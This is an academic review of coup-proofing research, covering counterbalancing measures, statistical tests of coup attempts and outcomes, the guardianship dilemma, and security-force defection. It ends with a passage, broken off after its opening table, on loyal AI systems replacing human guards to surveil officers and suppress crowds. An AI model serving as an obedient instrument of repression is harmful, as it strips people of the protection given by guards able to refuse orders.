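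It is also unclear what Jin counts as an attempt. About half of Powell and Thyne's attempts succeeded, so a list of all attempts should have about twice as many events as a list of successes. Yet his two regressions, which use the same 2,947 rows, have similar log-likelihoods (-410.0 and -413.5), which would be odd if one had twice as many events. Democracy also has a large negative effect on successes and none on attempts. Both patterns would make sense if "attempt" meant only failed attempts, but Jin does not say so. If it did, the result that holds after adding controls is that higher scores go with fewer failed coups, which is a much weaker argument for coup-proofing.

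Timing is another difficulty, because Jin does not mention using the previous year's score. If officers seize power in March and fill the cabinet by April, that year's row can contain both a successful coup and a low score that the coup caused.

Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, argues that rulers take fewer precautions as the danger of a coup rises, because the army can deter them by threatening one. Her estimates of coup risk, which also combine several indicators into a latent variable, support this. If she is right, Jin's regressions overstate what the precautions achieve, because low coup risk would be partly a cause of the precautions.

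Using this test as proof of validity also assumes that coup-proofing works. A perfectly accurate measure would fail the test if coup-proofing were ineffective, while a measure of something else that discourages coups would pass. Researchers who want to find out whether coup-proofing prevents coups therefore cannot use Jin's regressions both to validate his measure and to answer their question.

### Missing signs and signs that may point the wrong way

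The sixteen signs do not include ethnic stacking, family ties or the technical training of officers. Asad's Syria can therefore earn points for its parallel forces but none for having Alawites in the decisive commands. Of the five practices Quinlivan identified, only the parallel army and the overlapping security agencies appear in the form he described.

Jin counts money, his fifth practice, in reverse because he sees a richer army as a greater threat. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, expects autocrats to use military funds as private rewards for the armed forces, mostly as allowances. If Powell is right, an autocrat who cuts the military budget gives up one of his protections. Yet in Jin's model, a year in which Saudi Arabia spent less on its forces, including its subsidies to loyal tribes, would count as stronger coup-proofing.

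If spending cuts were more common where coup-proofing was weak, the correct a for spending cuts would be negative. The main model could not detect this because it requires every a to be positive. Jin also ran a version without that requirement and states that it produced stable estimates, but he does not report its a for spending cuts, which would have helped to settle the question.

### Keeping the signs apart

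Researchers can also use several indicators side by side instead of combining them into one score. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) did this for 1970 to 2001 in a study of whether coup-proofed regimes make up for weak armies with alliances or weapons of mass destruction. They used the logarithm of Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number of ground forces and a separate variable for regimes led by an ethnic minority. They noted other strategies, such as the use of proxy forces, but lacked the data to include them.

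Separate indicators show whether a result comes from divided forces or from minority rule, which no single score can do. The minority-rule variable also captures some of the ethnic dimension that Jin leaves out, although it describes who governs, not who commands the brigades. But two indicators cannot describe a ruler who relies mainly on purges or on a civilian in the interior ministry.

Brown and his co-authors also judge validity differently from Jin. They count it in favor of the effective number that countries with high values tend to be among those with the highest coup risk, since rulers in danger have the most reason to divide their forces, whereas Jin counts it in favor of his score that countries with high values have fewer coups. Both could be true of one good measure if frightened rulers take precautions and the precautions then work. But a researcher who accepts either pattern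 as proof could defend almost any measure, so it is better to measure danger separately and then count the coups at each level of danger.

Jin has published the files needed to reproduce his estimates, so a user can rebuild the score without the cabinet signs or the spending sign and see whether a finding depends on them.

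## Do the indicators predict coups?

Jin's regressions cannot separate deterrence from resistance, but other studies can. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, describe the plotters' decision with a formula that helps to explain why a ruler's precautions might affect one stage and not the other. The expected value of a coup is

E(U) = p × B + (1 - p) × C

where p is the chance of success, B is what the plotters gain if they win, and C is what they get if they lose, usually a large negative number. Officers attempt a coup if this value is higher than the value they put on leaving things as they are.

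Suppose officers value a successful coup at 10, a failed coup at -10 and their present situation at 0. With a 60 per cent chance of success, a coup has an expected value of 6 - 4 = 2, so they attempt it. If the ruler then creates a guard force that cuts the chance to 40 per cent, the expected value falls to -2 and they do not. But if the guard also takes money and prestige from the army, the officers may come to value their present situation at -3. They will then attempt the coup anyway, with a smaller chance of success. Counterbalancing can therefore reduce successful coups without reducing attempts.

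### Attempts and success in one model

Powell's dissertation tests several indicators on the same coups, using yearly data for 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008. It uses what he describes as a selection model. The first stage estimates the chance of a coup attempt in each country-year. The second estimates the chance that an attempt succeeded, using only the country-years with an attempt, with a correction because these are not a random sample of plots.

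Without the correction, a guard that prevents coups can appear to have no effect. In a hypothetical country, five strong groups of officers each have a 70 per cent chance of carrying out a successful coup, and five weak groups each have a 30 per cent chance. If all ten try, about five succeed, a rate of 50 per cent. The ruler then creates a guard that lowers every group's chance by 20 percentage points. The weak groups give up, and the strong groups try with a 50 per cent chance each. The number of successful coups has halved, but the success rate among attempts is still 50 per cent.

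The table gives Powell's coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. Negative coefficients mean fewer attempts or a lower chance of success. The rows use different units, so the sizes of their coefficients are not comparable.

| Indicator | Attempts | Success of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | -0.095 (0.038) | -0.262 (0.108) |
| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | -0.092 (0.053) | 0.062 (0.092) |
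| Paramilitaries' share of all personnel | -0.025 (0.022) | -0.096 (0.054) |
| Number of ground forces (Pilster and Böhmelt's data) | 0.009 (0.080) | -0.311 (0.167) |
| Belkin and Schofer's index | -0.042 (0.045) | -0.175 (0.107) |

The last three rows measure how far the ruler has divided his forces. None has a clear effect on coup attempts. All three are associated with a lower chance of success, but only at the 10 per cent significance level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. Spending per soldier is significant at the 5 per cent level for both attempts and success. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in spending per soldier lowers a country's yearly chance of an attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent.

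Powell also reports large effects for divided forces. Over the same percentile range, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 69 to 36 per cent when division is measured by Belkin and Schofer's index, and from 77 to 22 per cent when it is measured by the number of ground forces. The second drop looks too large for its coefficient if the variable is the effective number, which never exceeded 4.58 in the data Böhmelt and colleagues used. In the probit model Powell describes, which turns a score into a probability, a move from 1 to 2 would cut a 77 per cent chance to roughly 67 per cent, and even a move from 1 to 4.58 would cut it only to about 35 per cent.

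A plain count of organisations could have a wider range, and one of Powell's examples suggests that he may have used one. He writes that Pilster and Böhmelt's data cannot distinguish Togo from Kenya, which each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground. Togo's gendarmerie had 750 members, less than a tenth the size of the army, while Kenya's General Services Unit was a quarter of the size of the army. The effective number would distinguish them, at about 1.2 for Togo and 1.5 for Kenya.

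The estimate for ground forces also calls for caution because it rests on only 141 country-years with a coup attempt, and the one for Belkin and Schofer's index rests on only 83. Powell points out that 75 per cent of the data behind that index are interpolated, meaning filled in between the years for which figures exist. He calls the models logistic regressions in the notes under his tables. Such models would not by themselves correct for selection, so it is unclear how fully the estimates account for plotters who were discouraged from attempting a coup.

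Powell published a version of the analysis covering 1961 to 2000 as *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*. He concluded that structural coup-proofing and generous funding are both "effective deterrents of coup activity". In the dissertation's longer series, only funding is associated with fewer attempts. "Coup activity" can cover both attempts and outcomes, and readers who take it to mean only attempts will think guards and paramilitaries deter them more than the longer series supports.

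Powell's example, Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, has the same ambiguity. Mobutu took power in 1965 and at first tried to build a professional army. In 1966 his high command forced him to dismiss the prime minister, Colonel Leonard Mulamba, and he began to fear his officers. Spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, while the army grew from 25,000 to 55,000 men. Mobutu also created more units to protect himself, and by 1980 Zaire was in the top tenth of countries on both the index and the number of ground forces. Powell credits these units with deterring plotters. But spending per soldier rose as the forces were divided, and in his cross-national results, deterrence is linked to spending rather than division.

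Jin treats a cut in military spending as more coup-proofing, whereas Powell finds fewer coup attempts where spending per soldier is higher. The two do not necessarily conflict, because a ruler who dismisses half his soldiers and cuts the budget by a quarter spends more on each soldier who remains.

Spending per soldier also overlaps with national wealth. When Powell leaves it out, poorer countries have clearly more coup attempts, with a yearly chance of 3.5 per cent at the 20th percentile of income and 2.2 per cent at the 80th. When he includes it, income has no clear effect. He infers that wealth matters only because it pays for coup-proofing. Alternatively, spending per soldier may partly measure how rich and well run a state is.

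### A curve that turns at two equal forces

Powell's models assume that each extra step of counterbalancing has the same kind of effect. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, questioned that assumption after an earlier study found that dividing the military reduced neither coup attempts nor successful coups. They expected a U-shaped curve, in which the risk of a coup falls as a ruler divides his forces, is lowest at about two equally strong organisations, and may then rise with further division.

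The argument rests on polarisation and collective action. Polarisation is greatest when two blocs of equal size face each other, and plotters in either bloc know they will meet an equal opponent. Collective action is the problem of getting several parties to share a risky task. If a ruler has four equal forces, three could defend him against the fourth, but each may wait for another to start fighting.

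In data for 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster found strong support for the U-shaped curve in coup attempts but not in coup outcomes. Such a curve could explain why a straight-line test finds no relationship. If the yearly chance of an attempt were 6 per cent with one force, 3 per cent with two equal forces and 6 per cent with three, and as many countries had one force as had three, the best-fitting straight line would be flat.

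The turning point is hard to translate into advice about a particular country, because an effective number of 2 can describe either two equal forces or an army with two thirds of the soldiers and two rivals with a sixth each. In the second case, no rival comes close to matching the army. A researcher who finds a country at the bottom of the curve still has to check which case applies.

### Resistance once a coup has begun

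De Bruin's results are almost the reverse of Böhmelt and Pilster's. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed but that counterbalanced countries do not have fewer attempts. Part of the reason may be that she counts only forces that could reach a coup in time, whereas the effective number also includes troops that might make a coup harder to plan but would do nothing to stop one under way.

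De Bruin studied failure as well as success because many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, as Quinlivan did with Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. She points out that such cases cannot show whether counterbalancing or something else kept the ruler in office.

In her sixteen case studies, twelve coup attempts failed and four succeeded. According to The Strategy Bridge, she expected coordination to be difficult because commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so frequent contact between them looks suspicious. Plotters may also have to announce a coup before anyone has agreed to join.

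Plotters also face a commitment problem. They may promise to let a presidential guard keep its pay and position, but the guard has reason to doubt this promise because the ousted ruler could use the guard to start a rebellion. De Bruin found that commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, were much more common than coordination problems in the sixteen cases.

That comparison is limited because all sixteen cases are attempted coups. If separate forces prevented some officers from ever organising a plot, the comparison would miss those cases and understate the importance of coordination. De Bruin's cross-national finding partly answers this, because a strong coordination effect should lead to fewer attempts in counterbalanced countries. But resentment of a guard might also cause new plots while its presence prevents others, which would hide the effect.

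Guards may also defeat coups more simply, by preventing the ruler's capture. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, and that presidential guards make capture less likely. A free ruler can telephone commanders and appear on television, which gives waiting units a reason to think he may win. De Bruin's count could reflect this effect, but the effective number mostly would not.

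### Do new forces provoke coups?

De Bruin also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. This fits the example of the officers who come to dislike their situation more than they fear defeat. The army also has a reason to act quickly, since the new force is weakest before it finishes recruiting.

The effect differs by type of force. The Strategy Bridge reports that the risk of a coup attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a popular militia or an intelligence service, but did not change by a statistically significant amount after the creation of a presidential guard or militarised police force. De Bruin's historical comparison suggests something similar about the police. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba relied on paramilitary police and kept power. Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita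 built up a militia in Mali, and soldiers overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 and Keita in 1968. An army may resent a police force less because ordinary police duties do not compete with its own.

Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and the lack of a link for guards may reflect how few new guards there were. The result for intelligence services is more puzzling, because they have no brigades that could fight the army, so officers have less reason to see them as rivals. But a ruler who has heard rumours of a plot has good reason to create such a service, so the danger may have come first and prompted its creation.

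De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out this reverse causation, in which threatened rulers are both more likely to counterbalance and more likely to face a coup attempt. Powell's estimates show how strong the pattern could be. He puts the chance of an attempt at 38 per cent in the year after a previous one, 17 per cent after five years without one and 4.9 per cent after ten. If five rulers created new forces just after a coup attempt and five others did so after ten years without one, their countries would face an average risk of about 21 per cent in the next year, even if the new forces had no effect. That is more than four times the risk in a country that has gone ten years without an attempt.

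Rulers often act just after a coup attempt. After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, De Bruin recounts, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the military and public service and arrested political opponents. A failed coup may also be one of the safer times to divide an army, because it exposes disloyal officers and gives the ruler a public excuse. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* examines how coup failure affects counterbalancing in autocracies. If failed coups open the way for new guards, a researcher has to compare rulers for whom the same amount of time has passed since the last coup attempt. Otherwise the analysis will attribute to the new guard the coup risk that led the ruler to create it.

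De Bruin's finding that coup attempts do not fall with counterbalancing is weak evidence against deterrence, because rulers who counterbalance out of fear start at higher risk, which could hide a real effect. Reverse causation is less able to explain her finding that attempts succeed less often, because rulers who face strong plotters should, if anything, lose more often.

De Bruin's results are more vulnerable to the opposite pattern, suggested by Sudduth's research, in which rulers divide the army when its officers are too weak to stop them. Such officers would fail in a coup with or without a guard in their way. De Bruin checked whether military strength explained her results and found that it correlated only weakly with coup success and counterbalancing. This removes one version of the problem, but a large, well-armed military can still be too divided to act, and a check on strength would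 miss this.

Böhmelt and colleagues found that a country's own estimated coup risk had no significant effect on its effective number of forces, which is some evidence that reverse causation is limited. But that number barely reflects a small guard or an intelligence service, so we can learn little from this result about the new forces in De Bruin's data.

### Sixty-six factors in three million regressions

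All these results depend on which other causes of coups a researcher includes in the model. Gassebner and colleagues found 42 earlier studies that used very different combinations of causes, and they worried that researchers could choose the combination that supported their theory. They therefore used a method called extreme bounds analysis to test 66 proposed causes in many combinations.

Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, including 465 coup attempts. They included seven variables in every regression because at least a dozen earlier studies had used each of them. These are income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the number of months since the last one. For each of the other 59 factors, they ran the model with that factor and every possible selection of up to three of the remaining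 58, which comes to 32,568 regressions per factor. They then repeated this with a model that compares each country with itself over time, which excludes factors that never change. The two rounds total just over three million regressions.

A factor counts as robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lies on one side of zero. In the first round, 8 of the 59 factors passed, and only one passed a stricter 95 per cent threshold. In the second, 11 of the remaining 51 passed. Slow growth, government crises, strikes, repression, insecure property rights, a shortage of democratic neighbours and previous coups were all associated with a higher risk of coups. Income and democracy were not robust, although they are among the most common variables in the field.

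Characteristics of the military, including instruments for coup-proofing, also failed the test, while economic growth passed. This contradicts the conclusion in Powell's article that characteristics of the military matter far more than the economy.

However, three features of the test limit what it implies about counterweights:

- Its outcome is whether a coup attempt took place, and it does not ask whether the attempt succeeded. De Bruin's main positive finding concerns success, so it could be entirely correct and still not show up.
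- It uses each factor only in a linear or logarithmic form. A U-shaped curve like Böhmelt and Pilster's would tend to cancel itself out.
- Gassebner and colleagues stress that failing so demanding a test is not evidence that a factor has no influence, and that passing it shows correlation and not causation.

A factor can be associated with coups without a good explanation. Population growth, for example, was associated with fewer coups, which the researchers had not expected. The only earlier study they found on the subject, which covered African countries, had predicted and found the opposite.

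Purges also passed, but they go with more coups. Gassebner and colleagues group them with strikes and government crises as signs of an unstable country, whereas Jin counts a purge as a sign of coup-proofing, so a year with a purge gets a higher coup-proofing score. Either purges provoke officers, or rulers purge because they have detected a threat, or both. Powell found no clear effect of purges using two rougher measures, a fall in the number of soldiers and a fall in an ethnic group's political power. The second measures a change in government, which may not have reached the army.

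Monthly data also show the order of events within a year, which yearly tables cannot. Gassebner and colleagues report that 14 per cent of coups happen in a year that has already had at least one. In Fiji, for example, an election in April 1987 replaced a government led by indigenous politicians, and coups followed in May and October. In a yearly table, a guard created in November will appear to have failed if there was a coup attempt in June.

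The four cross-national tests use different samples and indicators, but their results can be set side by side.

| Study | Years | Effect of counterbalancing on attempts | Effect on whether an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Early 1960s to 2008 | None clear | Lower chance, weak evidence |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then possibly more | None clear |
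| De Bruin | 1960–2010 | No reduction, and more in the year after a new force | Lower chance |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 1952–2011 | No robust effect of coup-proofing | Not tested |

The evidence better supports the view that counterweights help a ruler survive a coup attempt but do little to prevent one. Powell and De Bruin both reach this conclusion using different indicators, and *The Myth of Coup-proofing* similarly concludes that rulers in the Middle East and North Africa stay in power longer while the danger of coups persists. Böhmelt and Pilster's results are a serious exception, and nobody has shown in a single model why their indicator affects attempts while De Bruin's affects success. Gutmann, one of the three researchers who tested 66 factors, later called De Bruin's book the most comprehensive account so far of whether counterbalancing works.

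For forecasting coups, each of these effects is small compared with that of a country's recent history. Powell estimates that coup risk is nearly eight times as high in the year after an attempt as after ten years without one, while moving from low to high spending per soldier cuts the risk by less than half. An LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, ranks military influence in government as the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. This may partly reflect past coups, because armies often gain influence in government through them. The ranking also raises the possibility that the six cabinet indicators in Jin's score account for much of the link between higher scores and fewer coups.

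### When the guard leads the coup

Most of this research treats the regular military as the attacker and the counterweight as the defender. Niger's presidential guard has been both. In March 2021 it drove off an attack near the presidential palace, two days before Mohamed Bazoum was due to take office. On 26 July 2023 the same guard detained Bazoum in his residence. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, its commander for more than a decade, declared himself head of state two days later. Bazoum had reportedly been planning to replace him.

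The guard's role in protecting Bazoum helped it to remove him. It was already inside the perimeter and controlled access to him, so it captured him before any other unit could move. The army command then backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. The commitment problem may also be milder when a guard seizes power than when the army does. The army can do without the old ruler's guard, but a guard still needs the army to defend the country, so its promise to leave the army alone is easier to believe.

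Five weeks later in Gabon, officers announced on television that they had taken power, minutes after the electoral authorities declared that President Ali Bongo had won a third term. They named General Brice Oligui Nguema as leader. He commanded the Republican Guard, the force responsible for protecting Bongo, and was reportedly the president's cousin, so family ties did not prevent the coup. Lieutenant Ondo Obiang, who led the 2019 coup attempt that the interior minister's forces helped defeat, had also belonged to the Republican Guard.

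On the day before each coup, the indicators would have counted the guard as protection. The guard would be a counterweight under De Bruin's criteria of command and location, and Jin's model treats having a presidential guard as coup-proofing. The guards would have added little to the effective number, because both were small compared with the other ground forces. A better headcount would not have helped, because the relevant facts were whether the commander expected to keep his post and whether anyone else could reach the president.

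Coups by the guard itself can cancel out the protection it gives the ruler. Suppose the army attempts a coup in 4 per cent of years and succeeds half the time, which gives the ruler a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year. A guard that cuts the army's success rate to 30 per cent lowers this risk to 1.2 per cent. But if the guard attempts a coup in 1 per cent of years and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it adds 0.8 points, and the total is 2 per cent again. A study that counted only army coups would therefore find that the guard protects the ruler, while one that counted all coups would find that it makes no difference.

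To tell the two apart, a researcher has to record which unit led each coup and which units resisted it. Without that information, a failed coup can be wrongly counted as evidence that counterweights work. In September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard, a counterweight to the army, seized the country's transitional leaders, but regular army units marched on the capital and forced the guard to give way within about a week. Country-year data would show a failed coup in a country with a counterweight, although the counterweight had staged the coup and the army had defeated it.

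## What counterbalancing costs in war, civil conflict and uprisings

Creating new forces may provoke coup attempts. Counterbalancing can also weaken a country in war, help turn a coup attempt into a civil war, and make security forces less reliable against a crowd. Rulers accept these risks because of the guardianship dilemma, so it matters whether the dilemma is as severe as scholars have usually assumed.

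### The dilemma and its critics

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, set out the usual reasoning before criticising it. A ruler facing stronger enemies needs a stronger army, but a stronger army has a better chance of overthrowing him. He can accept that danger or leave the state exposed. Costa Rica, at one extreme, has no army. By this reasoning, rulers run the greatest risk of a coup when a war or rebellion forces them to build up their troops.

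Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue that American counterterrorism strategy is quietly raising the risk of coups across West Africa. Benin seems to fit this argument, as members of its special forces attempted a coup in December 2025.

McMahon and Slantchev object that the enemy is still there after a coup. In their model, the ruler chooses a general and how many troops and weapons to give him, and the general then decides whether to attempt a coup. If he stays loyal or the coup succeeds, he must fight the enemy. If the coup fails, the ruler must fight the enemy without him.

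Suppose the general values ruling the country at 1, his present privileges at 0.25, and death or prison at 0. A coup has a 90 per cent chance of success, but attempting it subtracts 0.3 from its value to him whatever happens. Against a weak enemy that he would beat 90 per cent of the time, a coup is worth 0.9 × 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.51 to him and loyalty 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so he attempts it. Against a strong enemy that he would beat only 30 per cent of the time, a coup is worth 0.9 × 0.3 - 0.3 = -0.03 and loyalty 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so he stays loyal even though his army is no weaker.

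This result depends on a coup having a fixed cost for the general. A stronger enemy reduces the value of ruling and of loyalty in the same proportion, but it does not reduce this cost. Without the cost, the enemy's strength would not affect his choice.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coup takes place when ruler and general both know how strong the enemy is, because the ruler can work out how many weapons the general could have without turning on him. Even then, the army is sometimes too weak for the war it has to fight. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute coups to the ruler's uncertainty about the threat, which generals usually understand better because they specialise in judging it. A ruler who expects a small threat equips the army for one, which keeps him safe from a coup but leaves the country unprepared if he is wrong. A ruler who expects a large threat hands over more weapons,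 and the general uses them against him if the threat turns out to be small.

If McMahon and Slantchev are right, coups should be most likely in a long peace, when rulers and generals can come to disagree about possible enemies, and least likely in a long war. They cite research by Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely during wars. But soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to attempt a coup, and disagreement between rulers and generals is difficult to measure directly.

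Mali is a harder case for the theory than McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge. They use it to show that threats outlast coups, because the state still had to fight Tuareg rebels after officers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012. But the same rebellion, an obvious threat, had failed to keep the army loyal. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, describes doubts about the regime's commitment to the fighting and says the coup arose spontaneously while Touré was trying to calm a mutiny at an army base. Touré denied withholding resources from his troops. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general with fewer resources is less likely to rebel, so the model has trouble explaining soldiers who rebelled because they felt neglected.

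Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, questions another of the model's assumptions, that a general who loses to the enemy gets nothing. Paine points out that the military can also be disloyal by declining to defend the ruler against a rebellion or popular uprising, and that a competent army often survives the change of regime intact. Suppose the general facing the strong enemy expects to keep 0.2 under a new government if he stands aside. Fighting for the ruler is worth only 0.075, so he stands aside. If the rebels plan to execute the officer corps, standing aside is worth nothing and he fights.

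Paine concludes that only radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime make a competent army loyal. Rulers therefore have little reason to want a competent army, even one unlikely to attempt a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude the opposite, that a ruler should always appoint the ablest general and limit his weapons, because the ruler has to pay for weapons but not for ability. Paine's argument is more convincing for uprisings, where the opposition may want to keep the army, than for invasions or rebellions whose leaders intend to replace it.

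### The cost on the battlefield

An army fights worse when its ruler withholds talent or weapons. Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. Powell adds that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular army. Obstacles to coordinating a coup also make it hard for officers to coordinate an attack on a foreign enemy.

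Pilster and Böhmelt used battles from 1967 to 1999 to test the hypothesis that an army performs worse the more its government has coup-proofed compared with the opponent's. If this is right, two equally divided armies could fight each other for years without either showing an obvious weakness.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used a separate dataset on civil-military relations in wartime. They found that states whose regimes engage in coup-proofing appear substantially less likely to win, as do states whose militaries have a significant role inside the country.

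These comparisons could overstate the damage from counterbalancing, because badly run states may both distrust their officers and lose wars for other reasons. They could also understate it, because rulers who know that their armies are weak may avoid wars or find help. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown and his co-authors found that coup-proofed states tend to make up for their weakness by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Even if a regime wins with an ally's help, dividing its army has left it dependent on that ally.

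National results also don't show where in a country the army is weak. Government troops tend to be less effective the farther they fight from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing alters this relationship. One likely reason is that a counterweight must stay close to the ruler, so its weapons and best recruits stay there too. Powell describes a pattern of stable capitals and chaotic countryside in Africa, which the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst had noted earlier. Some rulers have kept power indefinitely while civil war continued elsewhere in their states. Such a ruler may accept a weak army in a distant province in exchange for a secure palace, although the people who live in that province suffer most of the harm.

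### When a coup attempt becomes a civil war

A counterweight that resists a coup can save the ruler, but the fighting may spread if neither side wins quickly. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that coup attempts are not particularly likely to lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight raises the risk.

She compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic. On 25 September 1963, military leaders overthrew President Juan Bosch without bloodshed, seven months after his inauguration. The Center for Systemic Peace attributes the coup partly to Bosch's attempts to assert civilian control over the military. The civilian junta that replaced him, the Triumvirate, never gained authority over the rival conservative factions inside and outside the armed forces, according to Country Studies' *Civil War and United States Intervention, 1965*. In April 1965 Bosch's supporters rose against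 it, and the clash between these "constitutionalists" and the pro-military "loyalists" quickly became a civil war.

The two events happened in one country nineteen months apart, so much was the same, including the geography and most of the officers. But in 1965 the country also had an unpopular junta and a deposed president with a following, and either could have widened the conflict even without a counterweight. The comparison helps explain how escalation happens, while the evidence that counterweights make it more likely comes from De Bruin's cross-national data.

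President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) partly as protection against his own army. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. In October 2021 their commanders, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, jointly overthrew the civilian-led transitional government. They then quarrelled over merging the RSF into the army, which the army wanted to finish in about two years and Dagalo in ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023 and spread across much of the country, driving millions of people from their homes.

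Dagalo faced the commitment problem that De Bruin describes. If he had given up his separate command, he would have had no way to hold the army to its promises. The counterweight also failed to protect Bashir, who had created it. When the protests came, both forces turned against him, which is closer to Paine's account of disloyalty than to a struggle between a loyal guard and a rebellious army.

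Standard datasets would count little of this as a cost of Bashir's policy. The war began four years after he fell, so a study that links each ruler's coup-proofing only to events during his own rule will miss it. Each side also accused the other of starting the fighting, and coders could reasonably disagree about whether the events of 15 April were a coup attempt.

### Defences against coups and against crowds

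Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that rulers cannot fully protect themselves from their officers and from the public at the same time, a problem she calls the coercive dilemma. To prevent a coup, a ruler needs several competing agencies that recruit from a narrow social group, whereas controlling mass unrest requires a single organisation that recruits widely, because it needs informants throughout society and must be able to act on what they report.

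Greitens expects a divided and exclusive security apparatus to be more violent because its agents have social and material incentives to escalate and lack the intelligence to identify individual opponents before a protest starts. A unified and inclusive apparatus can rely more on surveillance and early arrests. Her figures illustrate the difference in reach. Saddam's Iraq had eight overlapping security organisations with no coordinating authority, but only one internal security employee for every 5,090 people. Taiwan, where one bureau coordinated the work after 1955, had one for every 132.

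Chile allows a comparison within one regime. From 1973 to 1977, the secret police, the three armed services and the national police worked without a coordinating body. A single agency then took charge. State violence was high in the regime's early years and later fell, as Greitens predicts. However, the regime had by then killed, jailed or driven abroad many of its opponents, so violence might have declined without the reorganisation. Mehrl and Choulis find that secret police are associated with more abuse where there are at least two counterweights, which gives her view some independent support.

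Greitens's theory concerns forces that carry out repression, but some refuse. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that a nonviolent campaign is much more likely to succeed if the security forces defect, which includes standing idly by. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that defection is more likely under rulers who used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. She thinks this helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly when people protest. But rulers may also take many precautions because they already know that their soldiers are disloyal, so the measures may not be what causes defection.

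Greitens's argument and Dahl's finding together suggest that a divided security apparatus may produce both more violence and more refusal to take part in it. A favoured guard force can shoot into a crowd while neglected army units go home. A single national score for counterbalancing would not show which units used violence and which refused.

The Dahl and colleagues dataset on disloyalty lets researchers study these responses separately from coups. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) find that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent ones. They attribute the difference to what soldiers stand to lose by repressing, fighting or leaving. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd can usually do nothing and survive, but one facing armed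 rebels may be safer deserting or joining them. A researcher who counts only side-switching would therefore overestimate soldiers' loyalty during peaceful protests.

The reason for dividing the forces may also affect defection. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak, who distinguishes division for coup-proofing from division for specialised tasks. The type of division affects which side soldiers expect to win, and so whether they join an uprising. The effective number counts both kinds alike.

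### Which costs come from division and which from refusal

One way to sort these costs is to compare two imaginary rulers, one with a single force whose members can refuse his orders and another with several forces whose members always obey him.

| Cost | Single force that can refuse | Divided forces that always obey |
|---|---|---|
| The army attempts a coup | Yes | No |
| Troops stand aside, desert or change sides in an uprising | Yes | No |
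| The ruler keeps the army weak because he fears it | Yes | No |
| Rival forces take money and recruits from the army | No | Yes |
| Agencies compete and fail to share intelligence | No | Yes |
| Units coordinate badly in battle | Yes, if the ruler restricts contact between officers | Yes |
| Security forces fight each other | Only if the force splits | No |

The harms of dividing security forces mostly stem from the possibility that a force will refuse orders, because a ruler certain of obedience would have much less reason to set one force against another. War between security forces usually requires both division and refusal. When war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, most of the fighters in the Rapid Support Forces obeyed orders, but those orders came from their leader, Dagalo, who had refused to give up his command.

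## What loyal AI systems could take over from human guards

Loyal AI systems carry out the orders of one person or small group in place of people who could refuse. They might make a ruler confident enough of obedience to stop dividing his forces. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that AI could help an autocrat who distrusts his subordinates either by monitoring them, so that fewer shirk or conspire, or by replacing them. Progress on each varies across the parts of a guard's work.

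| Task | What human guards do | What a replacement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Watching officers | Recruit informers and report suspicious meetings | Access to messages, movements and financial records |
| Holding key sites | Control the palace, the broadcasting station and the roads to them | Armed machines, or control of doors and networks |
| Resisting a coup | Fight units that move against the ruler | Weapons that work without a willing crew |
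| Suppressing crowds | Identify, disperse and arrest protesters | Recognition software and physical force |

### Watching officers

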